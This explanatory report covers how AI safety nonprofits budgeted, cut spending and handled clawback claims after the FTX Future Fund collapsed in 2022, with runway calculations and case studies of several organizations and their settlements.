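# How AI safety nonprofits cut and reorganized after losing expected FTX money

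## What the Future Fund had promised and how the money disappeared

FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers deposited money and traded digital currencies, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to AI safety, research that aims to keep powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Much of that giving went through the Future Fund, a grantmaking program that the FTX Foundation opened in February 2022. The fund's entire team left that November, with many grants still unpaid. Nonprofits that had counted on the money then had to work out which staff and programs they could keep and what to do with any FTX money they still held.

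### The fund and its plans

Bankman-Fried founded the exchange with Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, and it began operating in May 2019. He also owned about 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that speculated in crypto assets for its owners. These details come from *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022), a sworn court statement by the restructuring specialist who took over FTX on the day of the bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance to make money to give away. He took the idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) explains that many of the movement's members think AI could cause human extinction, and that this belief lay behind the Future Fund's interest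 in AI safety.

In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the FTX Future Fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million in its first year and, in principle, as much as $1 billion. Bankman-Fried was the main donor. Wang, Singh and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, also made major contributions, but all four had made their fortunes in the same group of companies.

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, totaling about $20 million. The average AI grant was roughly $260,000, compared with $600,000 for everything else. Sixty of the 76 came through "regrantors", outsiders the fund had given budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. The team typically reviewed a regrantor's recommendation within 72 hours. The sums varied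 widely, from $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, to $37,500 for one person's research on AI safety.

Accounts of the fund's total grantmaking by autumn 2022 differ. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (ChainCatcher, 2022) treats the $160 million as staff grants alone and adds more than $50 million from regrantors. The lower total fits the June figures more easily, since the total was then $132 million and the team expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which would have brought it to $157 million. Neither total separates money paid from money promised.

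The most useful estimate for AI alone comes from The New York Times, as cited in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* in December 2022. FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, including a $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic. The Future Fund had earmarked the remaining $30 million or so for AI safety.

### Why AI safety groups planned for growth

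AI safety groups based their plans not only on the $30 million but also on money the FTX Future Fund had not yet promised to anyone. In its launch announcement, the fund invited projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The application form, as one reader quoted it beneath the fund's post, included a question about how much a project could productively use per year "at maximum scale down the road".

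In May 2022, Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism and a member of the Future Fund's team, wrote *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* in a personal capacity. He supposed that the fund might give $300 million that year, perhaps 30% of all the money that effective altruists would direct. He thought frugality had become less valuable, and projects that could absorb large sums more valuable. He acknowledged that funding could fall "by a lot, especially if FTX crashes", but urged people to prepare above all for growth in funding, because they could achieve more if it happened. He added that a movement that built the capacity to spend could later decide not to use it.

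That last argument suits a funder better than a small nonprofit, because a nonprofit builds capacity by hiring people and signing leases, and it keeps paying for them after the income stops. MacAskill also warned readers that the bar for funding remained high and that funders would not renew many of their seed grants. His essay is good evidence of the advice circulating in 2022, but not of how far any particular organization had built that advice into its budget.

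### The collapse

Early in November, the news outlet CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet depended heavily on FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Traders tried to withdraw $6 billion from FTX in 72 hours, according to DW's *Crypto exchange giant FTX collapses, CEO resigns*. FTX could not pay them. Williams's *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that FTX had held $16 billion in deposits and lent more than half to Alameda. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions from customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

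The Future Fund's team resigned before the bankruptcy. They wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They thought there were likely "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". A committed grant is one that the fund had promised but not fully paid. The team gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions as private individuals.

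Howcroft (2023), in the Reuters article *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, dated the resignation to 11 November. The resignation post is time-stamped 02:04 on 11 November, apparently in Universal Time, which was 9:04 p.m. on 10 November in New York, and its signatories wrote that they had resigned "earlier today". Reynolds (2022), in the CoinDesk article *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, also gave the day as Thursday, 10 November. So 10 November is the correct date in the United States, and the Reuters date probably reflects the time difference.

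Bankman-Fried agreed to resign at about 4:30 the next morning, New York time, about seven hours after the post went up. Ray replaced him and, as his first official act, authorized the filing for Chapter 11, the American procedure for restructuring a company's debts under court supervision. Ray's list of the group's cash includes one charitable entity, FTX Philanthropy Inc., which was outside the bankruptcy and held about $10.9 million. It is unclear how much of that belonged to the Future Fund, but even the full amount was only about 7% of the $160 million in awards. The people who processed the fund's grants had also left.

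### Five positions

An organization's next decisions depended on its relationship to FTX. There were five possible relationships, and an organization could have several at once.

Some groups had received FTX money and spent it. Their current budgets were intact, but they risked a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate demands that a recipient return money paid before the bankruptcy. The FTX estate is the legal body that gathers FTX's assets and pays its creditors. A group that had spent its grant would have to meet such a demand with other donors' money, so it had to decide how much of that money to hold back. Some of that money might not be available, because charities often hold restricted funds, which they may spend only on the purpose the donor named. Howcroft reported that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted one American lawyer by April 2023.

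Other grantees still had the money and had to choose whether to spend it, set it aside or return it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, had received $1.25 million and still had most of it unspent. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would leave the money untouched and intended to return it to FTX's customers or creditors. Many smaller projects could not make this decision alone because they had no legal entity of their own and worked through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money and handles administration for them.

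Groups with promised but unpaid grants had the most immediate problem. Losing a grant shortened their runway, the number of months they could operate on the money they had, at least if managers had been counting the promise as money. They could cut spending, look for another donor, or draw on an operating reserve, which is money set aside in case income stops. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest remaining funder of AI safety, soon invited applications from affected grantees.

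The clearest documented case of an unpaid promise is that of Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. He was relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant that had not arrived by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and he left the next day after failing to find any, according to Howcroft. A larger organization could cover a similar loss. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from a separate Bankman-Fried foundation when that foundation put the payments for 2023 and 2024 on hold. ProPublica's managers told staff that they would pay for the work from other resources, according to Kahn.

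Other groups had looser expectations, based on applications, conversations or hopes of renewal. The fund had encouraged such hopes. In June it had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, who had used only about $31 million of it, and Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they paid regrantors partly based on whether the fund later supported the projects they had seeded. Someone with a small first grant could reasonably see it as a trial for a bigger one. These groups had no contract for the money they hoped to get, so they could not claim it from anyone. They had to decide whether to remove the expected income from their budgets entirely, and whether to go ahead with jobs or programs that depended on it.

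Finally, an organization that never sought FTX money might still have built its strategy on the assumption that FTX would fund others. A program that trained new researchers, for example, needed somebody to pay them afterwards. FTX's giving had also taken pressure off other donors. Lightcone, a nonprofit that supports the AI safety and effective altruism communities, had accepted a Future Fund grant. In the comments under Beckstead and colleagues' resignation post, its representative explained that taking Bankman-Fried's money would leave Open Philanthropy and other funders with more to spend elsewhere, and that he had also expected it to give Lightcone more independence. After FTX collapsed, its former grantees turned to the same funders as everyone else. Groups without FTX grants therefore had to consider whether their own donors would spread their money more thinly, and whether it still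 made sense to train people for jobs that might not exist.

### The evidence and its gaps

Most of what outsiders know about these organizations' decisions comes from the organizations themselves. Some published statements within weeks. ARC called its decision "particularly straightforward" because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. A group that had already spent its grant on salaries and had no such supporters had much less reason to announce what it was doing.

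Fundraising appeals often contain the best numbers, including budgets and months of runway, but their writers had an interest in showing that the need was serious and that they had managed it well. Retrospectives have a different weakness, because their writers mostly belonged to organizations that survived, and they knew by then which choices had worked out.

Court filings are more reliable on what FTX owned and paid, though not on every point. Ray told the court he had no confidence in the balance sheets FTX's companies produced under Bankman-Fried. The filings also contain little about what grantees did after the money failed to arrive. Reporters reached some grantees, but several would speak only anonymously, and some details changed from one account to another. The fund's team wrote that it would probably be unable to honor "many" grants, but Kahn reported this as "most."

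An entry on the fund's public grant list is also evidence of an offer but doesn't prove payment. The list included $7.5 million for Our World in Data, a research website, but its founder told Kahn that its trustees had turned the offer down and that it had never received any of the money. A commenter on the FTX Future Fund's launch post noticed that a $470,000 grant to the nonprofit Charity Entrepreneurship, which was on the list at the end of August, had later been removed.

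Small recipients are the hardest to trace. By June, 119 of the fund's 262 grants were for less than $50,000, and many of those went to individuals who had no website and published no financial accounts. Organizations that closed quietly also left few records, and when an employer privately withdrew a job offer, often only the candidate and a few managers knew. The documented cases therefore overrepresent groups that stayed open and were willing to write about what happened, and they can't be used to calculate what share of the fund's grantees stopped hiring or shut down.

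## Calculating how long the remaining money would last

A nonprofit that had lost an FTX grant first needed to know how long it could keep going. The arithmetic is one division:

runway in months = usable cash ÷ monthly spending

The main difficulty is deciding which cash is usable. A manager starts with the money the organization has in the bank, leaving out grants it hasn't yet received. She then subtracts funds restricted to other work and any money the organization may have to return.

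Suppose a group spends $100,000 a month, has $1 million in the bank and is waiting for $400,000 from the Future Fund. Together, that money would last 14 months. If the $400,000 never arrives, the group has only its bank balance. If $200,000 of that balance is for a separate project outside the monthly spending, and another $150,000 is FTX money the group may have to return, the remaining $650,000 would last six and a half months.

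The spending figure has to cover the same activities as the cash figure. If the separate project's own money covers $20,000 of the group's $100,000 in monthly spending, the $650,000 has to cover only the other $80,000 a month and lasts just over eight months. The spending figure should also be a forecast for the coming months, because last year's average is too low for an organization that has been hiring.

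### What a cut buys

If a group cuts its spending by a fraction c, it spends (1 − c) times as much each month, so the same cash lasts 1/(1 − c) times as long. A 10% cut lengthens the runway by 11%, a 30% cut lengthens it by 43%, and a 50% cut doubles it. To extend a runway from R months to T months, a group has to cut its spending by a fraction 1 − R/T.

This assumes that the cut takes effect at once and costs nothing, but employees have notice periods and landlords hold tenants to their leases. If the group keeps spending at the old rate for w months before it cuts, its total runway is w + (R − w)/(1 − c). With a 30% cut, each month of delay shortens the runway by about 13 days, so the group loses fairly little time by waiting a few weeks to see whether another donor appears. The loss grows quickly with the size of the cut, reaching a full month for each month of delay at 50%.

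### AI Impacts: a small loss

On 22 December 2022, AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, reported that it had about $662,000, enough for five to eight months "depending on our frugality" (Stewart and Grace, 2022). It gave no monthly spending figure, but these numbers imply about $132,000 a month if the money lasted five months and $83,000 if it lasted eight.

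Two other numbers in the same update support this inference. The group wanted another $395,000 to $895,000 to cover 2023. Adding the cash it already had gives a budget of $1.06 million to $1.56 million, or $88,000 to $130,000 a month. Open Philanthropy had also recently given it $364,893 for three months of support, or about $122,000 a month.

The more expensive plan might have included another researcher, a 2023 internship program, more travel and training, and salaries closer to market rates. The frugal plan cost 37.5% less per month, so the same money would last 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6 times as long, or eight months instead of five. Much of the saving would have come from expenses the group had not yet taken on, so it could save the money without dismissing anyone. The group had grown from two full-time staff to seven during 2022, including one hire it was still completing.

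AI Impacts never received the Future Fund grant it had expected to cover its 2022 survey of 738 machine learning experts. Paying the participants cost around $30,000, enough to fund the group for seven to eleven days at its inferred rate of spending. Stewart and Grace didn't state the size of the expected grant, which may also have been meant to cover staff time, but even $90,000 would have funded only about three to five weeks. The survey was also finished by then, and if the group had already paid the participants from other money, the $662,000 was what remained after the loss.

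Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, mattered far more to AI Impacts' finances than FTX did. He had just given the group $546,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the $662,000 included all of that money, AI Impacts would have had $116,000 without it, or four to six weeks of runway. The collapse of FTX affected the group mainly by making its next grant harder to win.

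The group did win more money. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists $620,000 in general support for 2023, enough for about five to seven and a half months at the rates above. It also lists $345,000 for an expert survey on AI progress, which Open Philanthropy described as following its June 2022 support. It is unclear whether any of this money went toward the survey that FTX had left unpaid. The $345,000 was for a particular project, so it would not have extended the runway for the group's other work.

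### The Center on Long-Term Risk: cutting to gain time

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity, was in a tighter financial position. It studies how to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance through conflict between AI systems. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* reported a "short-term funding shortfall". CLR had cut its original 2023 budget by 30% and taken other measures, including voluntary pay cuts, to extend its runway to six months.

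At its original budget, CLR would therefore have had about 4.2 months of funding (70% of six months). This inference assumes that the 30% reduction included the pay cuts. If the pay cuts were additional, total spending fell by more than 30% and the original runway was shorter than 4.2 months.

The version of the appeal that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR, 2022) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum included three fundraising goals. The minimal goal was $750,000, to extend the runway from six months to nine. This implies that CLR was spending $250,000 a month and had about $1.5 million left. CLR did not publish the monthly spending figures in the last column below, which were calculated by adding each of the larger goals to that $1.5 million and dividing by the promised number of months.

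| Goal | Amount to raise | Resulting runway | Inferred monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | $250,000 |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | $306,000 |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | $312,000 |

If $250,000 was 70% of the original monthly budget, the full budget was about $357,000 a month. The main goal would then have restored roughly half of the cut, and the stretch goal slightly more. This fits CLR's description, in which the main goal would reverse some of the reductions and the stretch goal would let the team grow slightly.

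The main goal was nearly three times the minimal one, although it added only three months, because restoring salaries and programs would have made every month more expensive, including the nine that the minimal goal covered. By the inferred figures, those nine months would have cost about $500,000 more, and the three extra months would have cost about $920,000 in total.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2022 put core spending at £1.95 million, or about £162,000 a month. That is about $195,000 at the late-2022 exchange rate of roughly $1.20 to the pound. The supposedly reduced budget for 2023 was more than a quarter higher than the full budget for 2022.

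CLR may have planned to grow a lot in 2023, in which case part of the cut was to planned growth. The 2022 document also leaves out costs that another charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, paid on CLR's behalf. The $750,000 may also have included something besides three months of ordinary spending. The $250,000 is therefore a rough figure. The 4.2 months is more reliable because it depends only on the 30% and the six months.

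The same budget helps explain why CLR's staff took pay cuts. Salaries, employer taxes and pensions made up about 65% of core spending in 2022. A 30% reduction in that year's budget would have been about £584,000, or 87% of CLR's planned non-staff spending, including rent. An organization with those costs cannot save 30% by cutting only travel and catering, so it has to reduce pay, employ fewer people, or give up positions it had planned to add.

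But pay cuts alone would not have extended the runway by much. A 10% cut for everyone would have reduced total spending by about 6.5% and lengthened a 4.2-month runway by nine days. CLR did not say how much pay its employees gave up.

To have nine months of runway without new donations, CLR would have had to cut its original budget by 53%. It asked donors to cover that part of the gap. One reader asked whether a small donation would be wasted if the appeal fell short. A CLR representative answered that CLR might have to downsize, or downsize sooner, if it missed its minimal goal, but that short-term insolvency was "very unlikely".

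### How strong is CLR's link to FTX?

CLR's staff attributed the shortfall to "recent events" without naming FTX. Open Philanthropy used the same phrase for the FTX collapse in its call to affected grantees that November, so Effective Altruism Forum readers would probably have taken it to mean FTX. Circumstantial evidence also points to a financial connection between CLR and FTX.

Ruairi Donnelly, the chair of CLR's board, had been FTX's chief of staff. According to *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Donnelly had exchanged $562,000 of his salary for FTX's token, FTT, at five cents each. At his request, FTX sent the tokens to a Swiss charity he had co-founded, later called Polaris Ventures, which made millions of dollars by selling them. When FTX stopped withdrawals, the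 charity still had about $30 million on the exchange, according to CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*.

Polaris and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had worked closely together. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* describes CLR staff advising Polaris, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, on its grants. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, which uses the charity's current name, includes CLR among its past grantees.

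Polaris, a past funder of CLR, therefore had a large sum frozen at FTX, which could easily have caused a shortfall. But this doesn't show that Polaris had promised CLR a grant for 2023. Polaris also had much more than the money in its frozen account. Its equity was about $350 million in May 2021, according to the EA Forum, although most of that was in assets it couldn't sell quickly, and crypto prices fell sharply over the following year. CLR may also have been expecting money from the Future Fund itself, or from other donors who had lost money. FTX's collapse probably contributed to the cuts, but how much of the shortfall it caused is unknown.

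### CLR a year later

CLR did not run out of money. Jesse Clifton, who became its sole executive director in 2023, told donors in a review of that year that three employees had left, including the director of operations, and two people had joined. The summer research fellowship, which CLR had described as conditional on fundraising, went ahead with ten fellows, one more than in 2022.

Recruiting and supporting newcomers to the field went more slowly. Clifton blamed this on the departure of the staff responsible and on uncertainty about funding, which had kept CLR from immediately hiring a new community manager. The replacement had only just started when he wrote.

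He did not mention whether CLR had met any of its three goals or restored its employees' pay, and he gave no reasons for the departures, so we can't conclude that the pay cuts caused them. CLR was now $770,000 short of its target budget for 2024, which was close to its minimal goal of a year earlier. The earlier money was meant to keep CLR open long enough to apply to a large funder, while the new money was for hiring more researchers, enlarging the fellowship and running experiments that needed more computing power.

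### Rethink Priorities: planning for a longer gap

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on AI governance, animal welfare and global health, was much larger, with 58 permanent staff. It spent about $7.5 million in 2022. In a review and funding appeal that November, Rethink Priorities (2022) set its fundraising goals so that each of its research areas would start the next year with enough money for 18 months.

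Its managers then calculated how much they would have to raise under three plans for growth:

| Plan | Growth | Gap through end of 2022 | Gap through end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | Same number of staff | $5.3 million | $12.7 million |
| Moderate growth | About 25% in 2023 | $8.3 million | $20.0 million |
| High growth | 125% over two years | $13.0 million | $28.5 million |

The gaps widen quickly because a reserve measured in months grows with the payroll. If new staff add $100,000 to monthly spending, the organization has to find that $100,000 every month and also put another $1.8 million into its reserve. In the longtermism department, which covered AI, the gap through the end of 2022 was $700,000 without growth and $3.4 million with high growth. (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a major priority.)

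The gaps mean that Rethink Priorities had not reached its target of 18 months of runway. Its actual runway isn't public, but a rough estimate is nine and a half months, because a gap of $5.3 million equals about eight and a half months of spending at the 2022 average of $625,000 a month. The actual runway was probably longer. The organization had hired 32 people during the year, so by December it was probably spending more than its average, and the gap would equal fewer months. The estimate is also an average across departments, and a donor's restrictions could leave one team with much less than another.

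Rethink Priorities' fundraising forecasts had always treated pledged cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than other pledges, according to *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* by Wildeford, Davis and colleagues. In August 2022, three months before the collapse, its managers ran an internal simulation of losing FTX's money. They chose that scenario because FTX's funding was large and cryptocurrency projects often fail, and they had no inside information about the company.

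A simple way to discount a pledge is to multiply it by the chance that it will arrive. If that chance is 60%, a $1 million crypto pledge counts as $600,000 in the forecast. Wildeford and colleagues did not publish the discount they used or what they changed after the simulation. They did disclose that three teams had based their strategies partly on FTX funding for Rethink Priorities and for others, and that the leaders regretted not having shared their risk assessments more widely. The precautions seem to have protected the existing staff better than they protected the plans for growth.

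### What each runway made possible

When Rethink Priorities lost its expected FTX money, its leaders planned no layoffs or salary cuts. They mostly paused hiring in the three affected teams and put off some of their most promising new projects until they could find other funders. If the estimate above is about right, they had enough money to keep looking for about a year.

At its original budget, CLR could not safely wait to see what happened, because its money would have lasted only 4.2 months from December 2022, until April 2023. It hoped to win a grant from a large institutional funder in the first half of 2023, but the decision could easily have come after the money ran out. CLR cut pay to avoid that risk. Six months of funding took it to June, and nine months would have taken it to September, which is why its staff described the minimal goal as buying enough time to apply.

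AI Impacts had enough money for five to eight months, similar to CLR's six, but its managers had more freedom. They had lost little to FTX and could reach eight months by not expanding. CLR had already made cuts to reach six months, so if its fundraising had failed, it would have had to cut further from a smaller budget with fewer easy savings.

Rethink Priorities couldn't spend the money it kept for month 18 on research in month one, and donors could have given that money to a group with four months of funding left. This is a real objection to large reserves when money is scarce across a field. But a donor looking back can accept it more easily than an employer, who has to decide on the reserve before knowing which funder will fail.

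### Counting money that may arrive

An organization should calculate its runway without possible replacement grants, then calculate it again with them. For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as new salaries, it should count a grant as zero until the funder has committed to it, and preferably until the money has arrived. Averaging the two runways is misleading. For example, a group might have six months of runway and a 55% chance of a grant that would extend it to nine. The average is 7.65 months, but if the group spends as though it had that long, it has a 45% chance of running out early.

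Open Philanthropy's call for applications from affected grantees was the most obvious source of replacement money. Open Philanthropy guaranteed nothing and expected to reject "possibly a sizeable fraction" of applications. It aimed to answer applicants without urgent deadlines within six weeks, a third of a 4.2-month runway, and warned that some answers might take longer. Groups with plenty of money left could also apply, so an organization in trouble might be competing with them.

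Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had warned on 10 November that the funder would have to become more selective if FTX stopped giving. He gave figures in January 2023, in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. His staff had ranked nearly all of their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months and asked which they would still make. About 40% of the money would clearly have passed the new bar, or about 70% including grants they would now make only under certain conditions. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single estimate.

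That is the source of the 55% in the example above. The figure describes dollars that Open Philanthropy had already chosen to give, not any applicant's probability of success. Many Future Fund grantees had never passed Open Philanthropy's review, and 55% was probably too optimistic for them. It might have been too low for a group that the funder knew well, since the funder also promised to consider the benefits of stability.

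The call produced grants. Berger listed the call among the year's highlights in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, although Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022. Open Philanthropy later reported $753,162 in grants to individual Future Fund grantees who needed support while they changed careers. It recorded grants to organizations separately, so that sum excludes any money the nonprofits recovered.

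## FTX money already received: keep, set aside or return

In November 2022, a nonprofit that had already received FTX money could still pay salaries with it. But if the FTX estate later demanded the money back, the nonprofit might owe the full amount even after spending it. For a group with $400,000 of FTX money and costs of $100,000 a month, the grant would cover either four months of costs or none, and the group might not find out which for two years.

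### How a clawback works

Section 547 of the US Bankruptcy Code allows the recovery of some payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, or in the year before if the recipient was an insider, such as a director of the company. For FTX, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022. The rule is meant to stop a failing company from paying some creditors ahead of others, so it applies to payments on existing debts. A gift doesn't pay a debt, but an installment of a grant that FTX had already promised might, if the promise was legally binding.

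The rule on fraudulent transfers, section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, posed a greater risk to charities. It covers transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing. For FTX, that period began in November 2020 and included every grant the Future Fund paid.

The estate can win such a case by proving either actual or constructive fraud. Actual fraud means that the company made the payment with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. Constructive fraud requires no dishonest intent, but the estate has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money and was in financial trouble, for instance because it was insolvent. A donation almost always meets the first condition, because the donor gets little or nothing back. The estate still has to prove the company's financial condition at the time of each payment.

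Under either claim, a charity that accepted the money in good faith may keep it only "to the extent" that it gave the bankrupt company value in exchange. The statute defines value as property or the settlement of a debt. A grantee that spent $500,000 on AI safety research gave FTX no property and settled none of its debts, even if the research did some good.

Congress added an exception for charities in 1998. It protects donations of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and larger ones if they fit the donor's usual pattern of giving. But the exception covers only gifts by "a natural person", meaning a human rather than a company, and it does not protect against claims of actual fraud. It was therefore little use to charities that had received money from FTX's companies.

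Spending the money doesn't end a charity's liability either, although a judgment is harder to collect if the charity has no money left. According to SBLI, a bankruptcy law institute, the estate can recover the property from the first recipient or, if the court orders it, the property's value. The estate can also pursue later recipients, but they have an additional defense if they gave value in good faith and didn't know the original transfer could be reversed.

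The estate generally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's guide *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*. For FTX, that period ended on 11 November 2024. Many states have similar laws, often with a four-year look-back, and a bankruptcy estate can use those too. A cautious charity that had heard nothing from the estate would have had to leave its FTX money untouched for two years, four times as long as CLR's runway after its cuts.

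### The Alignment Research Center: hold the money, then return it

ARC could wait because most of its grant was unspent and it had other supporters to rely on. It believed that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and it planned to return the whole $1.25 million, including the part it had already spent.

ARC held the money rather than returning it immediately because it was not yet clear how to return it responsibly. A charity that paid FTX's customers directly, for example, might still have owed the estate the same amount. ARC also kept open the option of changing its decision if the facts changed, such as if customers unexpectedly got all their money back.

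In 2024, ARC reported that it had returned the grant to the estate, less its legal and administrative expenses. It did not publish the amount of those expenses.

### Lightcone: the money was already gone

Lightcone received about $4 million in FTX grants, all in 2022, according to comments on the Effective Altruism Forum by Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization. Lightcone used these grants mostly for the discussion site LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace that it closed in 2023. By the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent or contractually committed almost all of the money.

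Lightcone was also renovating a hotel in Berkeley to use as a conference center. After paying the renovation bills, it "completely ran out of money" by early 2023 and remained in deficit until about the third quarter of the year. Habryka asked his two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities.

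Meanwhile, the estate was trying to reach Lightcone through its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Habryka spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers and recalled that nearly all of them advised him to wait before answering. They doubted that the estate was ready to settle and warned that it would use anything he said against him. He followed the advice and left some of the estate's messages unanswered. In 2024, he called the advice "kind of a mistake" and said that "my lawyer told me so" was generally a bad excuse for immoral behavior, although he did not feel very guilty about his own decision.

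The dispute moved into court in November 2023, when CFAR asked the bankruptcy judge to throw out a subpoena from the estate (Lever, 2023, *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena*). Before the estate sued, Lightcone offered to settle for what appears to have been about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka wrote that the offer was more than Lightcone had left uncommitted when FTX collapsed. The estate rejected it and made no counteroffer.

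On 13 May 2024, FTX and four related companies sued CFAR, two Lightcone entities and the FTX Foundation. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the case as a fraudulent transfer claim under section 548. One of the Lightcone entities was a corporation that had never done anything, and its bank account held the $50 that Habryka had deposited.

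The estate wanted about $5 million, including $1 million that Habryka said Lightcone had never owned. FTX had put up the $1 million as a deposit for the hotel purchase, which closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. The escrow company was due to return the deposit to an FTX company around that time but couldn't reach anyone there. *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* (Lever, 2024) reports that the defense asked the court to dismiss the suit in July 2024.

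The case settled for $1.7 million, which Habryka disclosed in a fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). He described this as about half of what FTX had given, but it is closer to 43% of $4 million. Legal fees came to another 15%, or roughly $600,000, bringing the total cost to about $2.3 million, more than three times the rejected offer. Habryka also wrote that handling the lawsuit had taken most of his energy for a year.

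Jaan Tallinn and the parent organization of the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.7 million, but Lightcone has to repay much of it through smaller future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of any grant the fund's advisers recommend for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommended grants. Open Philanthropy had also stopped funding Lightcone, which had about $200,000 in the bank at the time of the appeal and needed to raise $3 million for the next 12 months.

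It is hard to tell whether silence made the outcome worse. Returning everything would have cost Lightcone $4 million, so it did better financially by fighting. But the discount may have reflected how little Lightcone could pay more than its lawyers' tactics. If so, Lightcone might have got similar terms a year earlier, with lower fees. The estate's refusal to make a counteroffer is some evidence against this.

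### Effective Ventures: full repayment

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, was the legal home of several projects that AI safety groups relied on. These included 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety research. In *EV updates* (December 2023), Zach Robinson announced that the two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

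The American charity paid $22.54 million of this, under a settlement the estate had asked the court to approve a month earlier (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). The British charity paid the other $4.25 million.

The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter in *Habryka's quick takes* thought these payments would have been much harder to recover. The 2018 money was more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt, and it was less clear that Alameda had been insolvent then. The 2019 payments were tiny. He suspected that Effective Ventures had no viable defense against returning the 2022 money and had agreed to repay it in full in exchange for keeping the older gifts.

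A fiscal sponsor that repays a grant may have to use money that donors intended for its other projects. Robinson said Effective Ventures paid the settlement only with money from FTX and from donors who knew about the settlement and supported using their gifts for it. He did not name those donors, though Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. Robinson also announced that the sponsored projects would become independent organizations over the next year or two, partly because the previous year's events had made the drawbacks of centralization clearer.

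The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on catastrophic risks, returned all of its FTX money through a settlement, as it announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds*.

### Comparing the options

Outside AI safety, GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, had also given away its FTX money. It had received $1.5 million through an intermediary, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell agreed and paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, which protected the charities it had funded from repayment demands.

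| Organization | FTX money at issue | Left when FTX collapsed | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25 million | Most of it | All, less expenses |
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million from 2022 | Not public | All |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million | None | $625,000 |
| Lightcone | About $4 million | Very little | $1.7 million, plus about $600,000 in legal fees |

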